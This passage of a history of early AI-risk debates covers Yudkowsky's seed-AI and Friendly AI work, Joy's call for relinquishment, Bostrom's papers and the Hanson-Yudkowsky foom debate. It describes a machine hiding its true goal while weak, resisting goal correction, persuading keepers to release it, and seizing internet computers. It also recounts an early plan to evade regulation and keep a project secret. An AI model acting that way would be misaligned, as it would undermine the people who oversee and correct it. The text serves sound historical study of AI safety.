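The essay, which he kept revising until 2001, begins with the assumption that computing speed doubles with every two years of research. Once machines with human-level ability do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Solomonoff had reached a similar infinity in 1985 but did not believe in it. Yudkowsky calculated that computers would match the brain's processing power in 2021, and added that he would like to reach that point sooner.

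Yudkowsky was in a hurry because about 150,000 people die every day, and he expected superintelligence to end death, disease and poverty. About 55 million people would die during each year of delay, which is a serious argument for hurrying if the machine is certain to help. But the world then had about six billion people, so if the machine might kill everyone, a year of preparation that cut the risk by one percentage point would save about 60 million lives on average. Yudkowsky did not make this comparison because he did not think this risk existed.

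### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

In September 2008, Yudkowsky explained his early mistakes in a series of blog posts, most of which are now on the website Read the Sequences. He warned that he was reconstructing his old reasoning from memory and found his early writings too painful to reread. His account of his motives is therefore less reliable than his account of his plans, which documents from the time confirm.

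In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalled someone asking how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, and telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this claim was obviously wrong because he had used his intelligence to work out his ethics, and he concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality." In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he described his old belief that a superintelligence could reason about right and wrong and "was bound to come up with the right answer." He had not asked where it would get a procedure for finding that answer if its builders could not supply one.

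By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he set out in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either life has a meaning or it does not. If it does not, every outcome has a value of zero, so that possibility cannot affect any decision.
2. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they do not know what it is.
3. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so people need a superintelligence to find it for them.
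4. If the superintelligence wipes out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, and nobody has grounds for objecting.

In the third step, Yudkowsky left the philosophical questions to the machine, as Good had suggested in 1982. But he went further than Good, because he thought he had shown that building the machine was right whatever it did.

The main mistake is the zero in the first step. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a universal morality exists, and that building the machine would then be worth 100. In the other 90 percent of cases, the machine kills everyone. If that outcome counts as zero, building is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 overall. But people would still prefer to live even if no universal morality exists. If their deaths count as −100, the total is 10 − 90 = −80.

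Yudkowsky had also avoided defining intelligence. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he explained that he had seen AI researchers define it as something narrow, such as logical reasoning, and then build a simple program that met the definition. He avoided that error by refusing to define intelligence, but this also let him treat skill at achieving goals and wisdom in choosing them as the same thing.

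### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky first took human extinction seriously because of nanotechnology. According to *Raised in Technophilia*, he was arguing in about 1997 or 1998 with people who thought it would be easy to defend against nanotechnological weapons, perhaps with impenetrable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had been ahead of defenders since 1945. He decided that people had to build AI quickly, before nanotechnology arrived, rather than becoming more cautious about technology in general. This was already his plan, but he now had "a different reason" for it.

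Yudkowsky (2000) soon set out a detailed proposal in *The Plan to Singularity*, writing that "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." His target date was 2010, though he preferred 2005. He described these dates as a deadline for beating more destructive technologies, not as a forecast.

The plan centered on a "seed AI," a program that would start out less intelligent than people and repeatedly redesign itself. Yudkowsky considered Lenat's Eurisko the best existing example. He did not think one small team could write such a program, so he wanted volunteers to develop the basic design as open-source software. Companies would first use it to find errors in code. The money they saved would support an AI industry, whose improvements would go back into the seed AI. Finally, a nonprofit would rent a supercomputer to run what he called the Last Program.

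Yudkowsky expected public opposition and wanted supporters to resist or evade regulation. If American laws became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. In a 1999 email, *The next 100 months*, he had described how he hoped the last stage would happen. In July 2007, the organization would obtain a day's use of the world's spare computing power and announce that it was testing an AI, in technical language and without anyone using the word "Singularity."

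Like Good in 1965, Yudkowsky argued that people needed superintelligence early to survive other dangers. Whether this justifies a race depends on how dangerous the superintelligence itself is, which his plan left out. The plan also required secrecy about the last stage, which would have made the omission harder for others to notice.

### The Singularity Institute and Friendly AI

Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, with early funding from Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur. In a note added to the plan, Yudkowsky said that most of it was now obsolete. He had come to think that a seed AI would need fewer resources than he had expected, and that a private team could build one without an open-source project or a new industry. The Institute's founding aim was still to create superintelligence, but its purpose later changed.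 Years after the founding, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky's change of mind began in 2000 when, as he recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, it occurred to him that people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Atkins would probably feel that way, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored his wishes. He began to work out a fallback morality that programmers could give the machine in case it found no universal one. He thought he was fixing a small gap in a sound plan, but he could no longer assume that the machine would discover a morality, and for the first time he had to ask how anyone would write one into a program.

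In the book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to describe the design of a benevolent machine, which he called a "Friendly" AI. He also analyzed how such a machine's psychology might differ from a person's. For example, it would not resent taking orders unless its designers gave it something like resentment. Wiener had thought that intelligence and obedience were incompatible. In response, Yudkowsky proposed building a machine that would want to help, so that nobody would have to force it to obey.

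Yudkowsky's central proposal was that a machine should treat its written goal as an imperfect description of what the programmers meant. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist when programmers try to correct it, because the correction would interfere with that goal. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, if a programmer said, "I made a typing error," the machine would treat this as information about its real goal and accept the change. He also recommended that a machine whose abilities suddenly began growing very fast should pause until the programmers caught up.

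This was one of the first detailed attempts to provide the docility that Good had required, but it shifted much of the difficulty to interpretation. The machine would still have to work out what its programmers meant, and they would need a way to notice if it misunderstood them.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky wrote that by 2001 he had accepted that AI could be dangerous, but still wanted to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money. He repeated his old arguments against relinquishment. Because he had changed his mind in small steps, he could keep most of his plan by adjusting his justification for it each time.

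### The decision to stop in 2002

Yudkowsky finally gave up the old premise when he began thinking of intelligence as an optimization process, a change he described in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. An optimization process is a system that steers the world toward outcomes that rank high by some measure. A chess program, for example, steers the game toward winning positions. The same skill could serve almost any measure, and getting better at steering does not make a system choose a measure that people would approve of. In late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 proposals and concluded that carrying them out would have killed everyone.

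In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that he then had to say, "I don't know how to do this yet." He thought few people in the field were free to say this, because audiences and investors wanted programs. Researchers often told him that if they delayed to work on safety, less careful rivals would beat them. He had once said the same. He now thought that these researchers vividly imagined losing the race but did not really believe that their own machine could kill people.

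A project could be the safest of several and still not be safe enough. Yudkowsky compared his past self to someone about to step on ground that might contain a landmine. The only safe rule for such a person was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Taken literally, this rule would prevent anyone from ever building the machine. When Samantha Atkins, a reader of the post, objected that nobody could be completely certain, he replied that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted a precise statement of what Friendliness meant and a mathematical proof that the initial program had that property, assuming the computer chips worked properly. Such a proof would be valuable, but it could only be as good as the statement of Friendliness, which nobody had written.

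He did not conclude that all work toward superintelligence should stop. In a message of 9 December 2002, which another reader quoted beneath the post, he said he would like to see organizations try to enhance human intelligence, as Vinge had suggested. He offered to share his ideas with anyone who could provide at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems. He wrote that society was not paying enough attention to support this, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking," referring to the trend toward more computing power for the same money.

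In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed what a Friendly AI should aim for. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and would act where those wishes agreed. The proposal was partly a response to Minsky's point that people have no single, definite desire. Yudkowsky warned that making a self-modifying machine keep this aim would be harder than choosing it.

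### Arguments on the mailing lists

Yudkowsky developed most of these ideas on two email lists. The Extropians list, where he had announced his first essay, attracted people who wanted to use technology to extend human life and abilities without limit. He started the other list, SL4, for people who already took superintelligence seriously. Its name stood for "shock level four," the highest level on a scale he had devised to rate how startling ideas about the future are.

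A message in a December 2004 thread, *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, shows the tone of SL4. The writer complained that people kept bringing up their doubts about AI's power while planning for the case in which it was powerful. The writer argued that someone who gives that case a 60 percent chance should plan as though it were certain, then give the plan 60 percent weight. Counting the doubt again at every step would make the plan seem less important than it is. This reasoning is sound for one assumption. But if the plan also depends on a fast takeoff and a particular kind of machine, each of those has its own probability, and a group that takes them all for granted can easily forget to multiply the probabilities together.

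Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, disagreed with Yudkowsky about both the machine's design and the politics. In 2001 he proposed building machines that recognized happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and valued it above all else. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the solar system with microscopic smiling faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence could certainly tell a happy person from a tiny picture of a smile.

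Hibbard was surely right that a machine could recognize the difference, but it may still pursue whatever it was trained to value. Its builders would have to connect that better understanding to its goal, which is the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. In a 2003 critique, Hibbard also said that the Institute had neglected politics. He expected powerful companies and governments to build AI for their own purposes unless the public insisted on safety rules, and they could ignore even an excellent theory of Friendliness.

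List members also debated containment, and in 2002 Yudkowsky used role-play tests to argue that people could not be relied on to keep a persuasive machine confined.

### Why control might come too late

Yudkowsky made his fullest argument about timing in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 Oxford University Press collection on global catastrophes. He gave three main reasons why people might learn to build superintelligence before they learned to control it.

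The first was that a safe machine has to meet more requirements than a capable one. A capable machine has to be good at reaching some goal, but a safe one also has to have the right goal, and most possible goals leave no room for people. Testing may not reveal whether a machine has the right goal. Yudkowsky retold a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It did well even on photographs they had held back for testing, but the army found it useless. All the tank photographs were from cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Similarly, a machine might behave well while it was weak because pleasing people served its goal, and then behave very differently once it had other options.

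Yudkowsky thought a machine with the right goal would try to keep it, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. De Garis had overlooked this possibility. But a machine with a bad goal would protect that goal too, so builders might get only one chance to choose the right one.

Yudkowsky's second reason was that people could not simply add Friendliness to a finished machine. Researchers had spent decades improving neural networks, whose users cannot see how they reach a decision, and evolutionary methods, which produce programs that work in tests but may also do other things. Neither was designed to preserve an exact goal through repeated self-improvement. He compared this to the Y2K problem. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, and companies later paid heavily to correct the software. His nightmare was that everyone would have powerful methods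 that could produce only unsafe machines, and that making safe ones would mean redoing decades of work.

People also could not count on a warning, because decades of slow progress could precede a very sudden change. Yudkowsky pointed out that the speed of AI research is a poor guide to how fast an AI will improve once it exists, just as the speed of physics research is a poor guide to the speed of a nuclear reaction.

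His third reason was cheaper computing. Forecasters such as Moravec had asked how much hardware a human-level machine would require. Yudkowsky thought it made more sense to ask how much researchers would have to understand to build one, because they need to understand less as computers improve. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence by trial and error with no understanding. Faster computers help people combine methods they barely understand until something works, but he saw no reason they would help anyone give the result a good goal.

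Cheaper computing could let researchers build a superintelligence before they can control it, even if they would otherwise have learned control first. Suppose they start with no understanding of intelligence and gain one unit a year. Control requires 20 units, and building a superintelligence on today's computers requires 30. If computers never improve, researchers learn to control the machine in year 20 and to build it in year 30. If cheaper computing reduces the requirement for building by one unit a year, it falls to 15 units by year 15, when researchers have enough understanding to build the machine. They still don't learn to control it until year 20, five years after they can build it.

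The example assumes that computing power contributes nothing to control. But faster computers could help researchers check longer proofs and run more experiments on the machines they are trying to understand. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that computing power help people build superintelligent machines more than it helps them control those machines, but he did not measure the difference.

Yudkowsky preferred to speed up work on Friendly AI, which a small group could do without anyone's permission. He did not propose a ban, because he thought any strategy requiring everyone's cooperation would fail. In a 2025 book, however, he and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt.

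### Objections from people building AI

Ben Goertzel, who ran his own general AI project and for a time directed research at the Singularity Institute, thought that a theory of safety would have to develop alongside working systems. He expected researchers to learn how machines acquire and change their goals by raising simple, childlike ones and watching them. On this view, trying to complete the theory first is like trying to work out aerodynamics without ever seeing anything fly. Commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Goertzel pointed out that Yudkowsky's supposedly unusual position, studying a problem because one isn't ready to build, was just "theoretical AI research" and quite common in universities.

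Goertzel had a good reason to doubt that anyone could design safeguards for a machine whose workings nobody knew yet. But his approach requires that weak machines resemble strong ones closely enough for people to learn useful lessons from them, and that people have time to apply those lessons. A fast takeoff would remove much of that time. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later critique, argues that in the early or mid-2000s it was unreasonable to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because its advocates had not yet answered many possible objections. Yudkowsky began debating fast takeoff with Hanson in late 2008.

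Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, told Yudkowsky in the same comments that he thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful machine, so a group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race and have no effect. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence), even if that only improved the odds. Yudkowsky answered that safety was not a separate part that builders could add in larger or smaller amounts: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, said there was no point in getting somewhere faster without knowing that the result would be good.

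A commenter called Yvain asked how much safety research a careful group should do before building a superintelligent machine. Suppose that waiting five years would give the group a 50 percent chance of building a safe one, but that everyone dies if a rival builds a superintelligent machine first. If *r* is the chance that a rival does so within those five years, waiting gives the group a 0.5 × (1 − *r*) chance of success. The group should compare this with its chance of success today.

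| Chance of success if the group builds now | It should wait unless the chance of a rival building first exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 98 percent |
| 10 percent | 80 percent |
| 25 percent | 50 percent |

Legg's advice makes sense in the bottom row, where a partly developed safety theory already gives reasonable odds. Yudkowsky believed that everyone was in the top row or worse. A group that privately believes it is in the bottom row will go ahead even if it is wrong, and in 2008 nobody could reliably estimate the number in the first column.

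## Giving up research or reordering it, 2000 to 2003

In April 2000, Yudkowsky still wanted to build superintelligence before anyone could build dangerous nanotechnology. That month, in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) asked people to give up the most dangerous research in both fields. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. According to Karin (2000), he had co-chaired a committee that advised the US president on information technology. His essay appeared in *Wired*, a magazine known for its enthusiasm about computers, and few readers could dismiss him as fearing machines because he didn't understand them.

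Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar. Kurzweil expected people to merge with robots. He gave Joy part of a forthcoming book, which quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because this brought better results. Eventually, he wrote, people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide."

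In Good's 1970 story, the machine schemes to keep anyone from reaching the switch. In Kaczynski's scenario, the machines' owners can reach the switch at any time, but they depend on the machines too much to turn them off.

### Why Joy grouped three technologies

Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because he thought their products could all copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, but one bot can become many. If the number of replicators doubled every hour, one would become about 17 million after a day and 280 trillion after two. A small laboratory accident could therefore spread worldwide before anyone had organized a response.

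He also thought small groups could misuse these technologies. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas the new technologies would require mostly knowledge. Companies were developing them for profit, so governments could not simply keep the work inside national laboratories.

Joy expected computers in 2030 to be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which would make an intelligent robot possible by then. From there, he wrote, it was "only a small step" to a robot species that made improved copies of itself. He doubted that this would go well, because decades of trying to make software reliable had led him to think that people tended to overestimate their ability to design things.

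Self-replication explains the danger of a virus or a nanomachine better than the danger of superintelligence. A virus has no plans and does harm mainly by multiplying. A single superintelligent machine could be dangerous without copying itself, if it could design weapons or persuade people to act for it. Grouping the three fields together made one policy seem suitable for all of them, but a rule against replicators would leave much of the problem of controlling intelligent machines unsolved.

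### The example of the atomic scientists

Joy took his main historical lesson from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Its scientists had feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. After Germany surrendered, some of them thought the work should perhaps stop, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for continuing. Joy suspected that the work really continued because of momentum, since the first test was nearly ready. An early calculation had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The scientists went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million.

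Attempts to control the atomic bomb came too late to prevent an arms race. The United States proposed international control in 1946, but the United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Scientists began the Pugwash conferences on arms control in 1957, and Joy thought they started about 15 years too late. He concluded that scientists must think about a project's consequences before it becomes hard to stop, and take personal responsibility for refusing dangerous work.

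He thought people in 2000 had one advantage over the atomic scientists, since they were not at war with an enemy who threatened their civilization. But they might get less warning, because the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly, whereas the last step to the atomic bomb was large and difficult.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy rejected Drexler's active shields because a shield able to destroy replicators throughout the world might attack living things by mistake, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative. By this he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." It would require several things:

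- Inspectors would have to check laboratories and computer networks on a scale never attempted before.
- Companies would have to reveal work they normally kept secret, in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Everyone would lose some privacy.
- Scientists and engineers would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal cost.

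People would also have to agree on what to give up, and Joy did not say what the limits should be. He admitted that this would be harder than with nuclear technology, because the same research often had both commercial and military uses.

Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by an international ban in 1972. The example supports him only in part. The Soviet Union joined the ban and then secretly ran an enormous weapons program. The American decision still made sense, because the United States had decided that developing these weapons would mainly help its enemies copy them. A government would find it much harder to give up superintelligence alone if it expected the technology to bring it great wealth or military power.

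### Whether bans can work

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, but objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of a trend toward smaller parts in every industry, so there was no central project to close. He also argued that a broad ban would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, drive the research underground, and leave terrorists with "a monopoly on deadly expertise." Vinge had similarly claimed in 1993 that bans merely ensure someone else gets there first.

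Kurzweil called relinquishing technological progress "economic suicide" for a company or nation. This is a good objection to one country giving up a valuable technology alone, but if every country gave it up, nobody would fall behind, which is why Joy stressed verification so heavily. Forcing researchers to work in secret would also slow them down, since they would have trouble raising money, hiring specialists and building factories. How much it would slow them depends on whether the work needs large and expensive installations, as do Drexler's doubts about verification.

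In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More replied to Joy that nuclear weapons technology had spread even though it was terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called relinquishment "a utopian fantasy" and said that enforcing it by coercion would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia." But by 2000, 55 years after the first bomb, only eight countries had nuclear weapons. That is a failure if safety requires that nobody else ever gets the technology, but a fairly good result if people need only a few decades to prepare a defense.

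Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would forbid particular designs. He supported a guideline from Drexler's Foresight Institute against building devices that could replicate in a natural environment. Another proposal, the "Broadcast Architecture," would make every replicator get its instructions from a secure central server, so that cutting off the signal would stop it. These rules are sensible for mindless machines but would do less to restrain an intelligent one, which might write its own instructions. Kurzweil proposed no comparable rule for intelligent machines.

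He took some comfort from how quickly defenses against computer viruses had developed. He estimated that the damage from viruses was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit of computers and networks, and he expected people to respond much more intensely to replicators that could kill. But programmers usually learn to stop a new virus after it has infected some computers, and the owners can then repair the damage. If a replicator could kill everyone, people might not get the chance to learn from its first outbreak.

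### Whether societies adapt in time

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, accused Joy of "tunnel vision," of looking at what a technology could do and ignoring the governments, courts, protesters and customers who influence what becomes of it. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable a year earlier, but since then companies had faced protests and boycotts, and Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

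Brown and Duguid gave more examples in a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. In the eighteenth century, the economist Thomas Malthus argued that population doubles at regular intervals while food supply grows only by a fixed amount in each interval. If population doubled every 25 years, it would grow 256-fold over 200 years, while food supply would grow ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up, because farming improved and people in cities wanted smaller families.

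Brown and Duguid applied the same reasoning to replicators, which need energy, materials and suitable surroundings. The first artificial ones would probably be too fragile to survive outside a laboratory. This is a strong reply to anyone who simply extends a doubling curve, as in the example of the hourly replicator. But it holds only if the limits take effect before the damage becomes unacceptable, and Brown and Duguid did not claim that they always would.

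Their examples give mixed evidence about whether societies adapt in time. Opponents of genetically modified crops acted before any catastrophe, but shoppers gave up little by refusing the products. Resistance to nuclear power grew partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which societies survived and could learn from. Public pressure did much less to slow nuclear weapons, which governments thought they needed for their survival and built by the tens of thousands. Superintelligence could be both a popular product and a military advantage, so the kinds of opposition that met modified crops and nuclear power might not be enough.

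Brown and Duguid were also reassured by how limited robots were. They wrote that robots could not learn "in any significant way," and noted that experts at a robotics conference in 2000 had rated the possibility of robots displacing people zero on a scale of zero to five. These were fair observations about robots at the time, but machine learning has since overcome much of that weakness.

Brown and Duguid thought society would have to work to adapt. They called for new institutions like those founded in the early twentieth century and at the start of the atomic age. They hoped people would heed Joy's prediction and so keep it from coming true. This brings them closer to Joy than their criticism suggests, since someone would still have to notice the danger and begin the work early enough.

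### Changing the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had discussed these questions with Joy, gave a different answer. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he explained that people had learned to handle wars, epidemics and accidents by trial and error, which doesn't work for a disaster that ends human history. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of such a disaster below 25 percent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

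Bostrom considered the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology the most likely cause of sudden extinction. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth on his list. He imagined people asking a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turning the solar system into a giant calculator and killing the person who asked.

Bostrom agreed with Joy's critics that probably nobody could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. Even a strict ban would have gaps, and with self-replicating weapons a single gap could be fatal. Even if a technology was certain to arrive, however, its arrival could still be sped up or delayed, so Bostrom proposed differential technological development. Like Drexler, he wanted to delay dangerous technologies and hasten protective ones.

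Suppose a dangerous replicator will arrive in 20 years and a defense against it in 30, and that each year with the replicator but without the defense has a 5 percent chance of disaster. The chance of getting through *n* such years is 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Policy | Replicator arrives | Defense arrives | Years without defense | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 | 40 percent |
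| Delay both by 5 years | Year 25 | Year 35 | 10 | 40 percent |
| Delay only the replicator by 5 years | Year 25 | Year 30 | 5 | 23 percent |
| Double the speed of all research | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 23 percent |
| Delay the replicator and hasten the defense by 4 years each | Year 24 | Year 26 | 2 | 10 percent |

In this example, slowing everything equally does not reduce the risk. A ban that delays only the replicator by five years nearly halves the risk, even though the ban eventually fails. This weakens the objection that bans are useless because somebody will eventually evade them. It also shows that a ban is more useful when people use the time to build a defense.

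The policy requires people to know which research is protective, and they can be wrong. Bostrom described Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus to control mice. They accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and published the results. Research on defenses can also teach people how to attack, which was part of Joy's objection to shields.

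Bostrom thought research that helped attack and defense equally was still useful if responsible countries did it, because it increased their lead over potential enemies. But most governments consider themselves responsible, so several could use this argument to justify a race.

Reordering research may also require force. Bostrom thought that if a country refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology before a defense existed, and persuasion had failed, other countries might have to attack it preemptively as a last resort. His restrictions would be temporary and narrower than Joy's, but enforcing them could be more violent than anything Joy had proposed.

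### Whether to hasten superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) argued that superintelligence was among the technologies most worth promoting, despite its dangers. He warned that the first superintelligence might be so powerful that nobody could stop it from achieving its main goal, so its designers had to choose that goal well. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would turn the Earth into paperclip factories and resist any attempt to change that goal. Bostrom therefore wanted a superintelligence's top goal to be friendliness, and he thought that all people, at least, should share in the benefits.

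Bostrom expected a friendly machine to stay friendly, for the same reason that Yudkowsky's Gandhi would refuse the pill. This reasoning may not apply to people, who often lack one clear goal, but he saw it as a good reason to give a superintelligence an explicit one. Like Yudkowsky, he thought the machine could help work out what its builders really meant, but that it would need a suitable goal first.

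Bostrom argued that if superintelligence was feasible, people would probably have to take the risk of building it sooner or later. If it came first and went well, it could protect them from the dangers of nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would face those dangers and then the dangers of superintelligence. He concluded that the safest course seemed to be building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

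This is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's case for outracing nanotechnology. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity if it arrives first, and superintelligence has a 30 percent chance whenever it arrives. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent. If superintelligence comes first, the chance is 70 percent, assuming that a superintelligence that doesn't destroy humanity removes the risk from nanotechnology.

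But the extra years might also help people make superintelligence safer. If waiting reduced the risk from superintelligence from 30 percent to below 12.5 percent, the chance of surviving both technologies would exceed 70 percent (0.8 × 0.875), and waiting would be better. Bostrom did not estimate how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. His advice to use great care could therefore conflict with his advice to hurry, and he did not say how much care was enough.

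### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, another paper from the same year, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much might be lost by delaying technological progress if future people matter as much as present ones. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. Each second of delay in settling it would then lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

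Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, even though these figures seem to support developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a tiny fraction of the available time, whereas extinction would waste nearly all of it. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

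To see where such a number comes from, let *T* be the number of years for which the resources remain usable, *p* the chance that humanity survives to use them, and *v* the value of each year of use. Without a delay, the expected value is pTv. If a delay of *D* years raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, the expected value becomes (p + 0.01)(T − D)v. The two are equal when:

D = 0.01T/(p + 0.01)

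If *T* is one billion years and *p* is 0.99, the delay that people should accept is 10 million years. If *p* is 0.75, it is about 13 million, and if *p* is 0.5, nearly 20 million. These figures grow in proportion to *T*. When *T* is one billion years, a one-year delay is worth accepting if it reduces the risk of extinction by as little as one in a billion.

The calculation assumes that waiting is safe. If other dangers added 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk each year, a one-point improvement in the safety of superintelligence would justify waiting only about ten years, not ten million. People who accept Bostrom's ethics can therefore still disagree about whether to hurry. His two papers are consistent because he thought that building superintelligence early but carefully would reduce the total risk.

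The result also depends on giving distant years full weight. If people value each year 1 percent less than the year before, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of only about one year. Bostrom noted that utilitarians usually reject such discounting, because they think a person's happiness matters equally no matter when they live.

Bostrom used his title phrase, "astronomical waste", for the loss caused by delay, but according to the EA Forum's entry on the term, later authors often use it for the loss that extinction would cause.

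Bostrom also considered people who think their obligations are mainly to those who already exist or will exist anyway. On this view, failing to create trillions of future people harms nobody. Extinction would still be terrible, since it would take perhaps 40 years, on average, from each of the six billion people then alive. But many of them would die of old age during a long delay, and some might have lived enormously longer if advanced technology had arrived in time. Bostrom concluded that someone with this view would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of delay, and give much more weight to speed. He did not calculate the balance in 2003, but in 2026 he published a model of it for people now alive.

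## The dispute over whether it was too early, 2008 to 2016

In 2003, Bostrom advised people to build superintelligence as soon as possible but with great care. Whether they could do both depended partly on how suddenly machines would improve. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a machine improving itself very quickly.

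### One project or many

Hanson asked readers to imagine that a company called UberTool wanted them to invest. It made tools that helped it make better tools, and it planned to keep the improvements to itself until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should find it more believable when the tools were artificial minds.

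The closest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He understood what computers could do long before most people, and he had a skilled team working on his plan. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

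Yudkowsky thought the important difference was that Engelbart's tools had left the engineers' brains as they were. Natural selection produces better animals without changing much about how selection works, and scientists make discoveries with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. But a machine that could rewrite its own program would also be improving its ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky therefore saw little point in extending past growth curves to predict how fast such a machine would advance.

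Hanson answered that if changes of this kind mattered most, they should have caused the largest accelerations in history. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record and thought perhaps two fitted Yudkowsky's theory. He added that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seemed to have sped up growth by similar amounts, although the theory seemed to make the arrival of humans much more important than the other two. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into the theory, and that he himself had not been thinking of farming at all. Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should worry that such a change would cause an acceleration in the future.

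Yudkowsky could fairly say that a machine able to redesign itself had no precedent, but that also meant history could not support his prediction. Hanson's example of Engelbart's failure shows that good tools did not make one team of people unstoppable, but it is weak evidence about a mind that its owners could copy and run much faster.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead. The lead will be larger if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if the first to arrive can easily seize and defend valuable resources. It will be smaller if competitors share standards, need one another's products or can copy one another's discoveries. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry spread more evenly, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked more easily. Yudkowsky accepted these factors. He added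 that an AI might take over poorly defended computers on the internet and then keep other AIs out.

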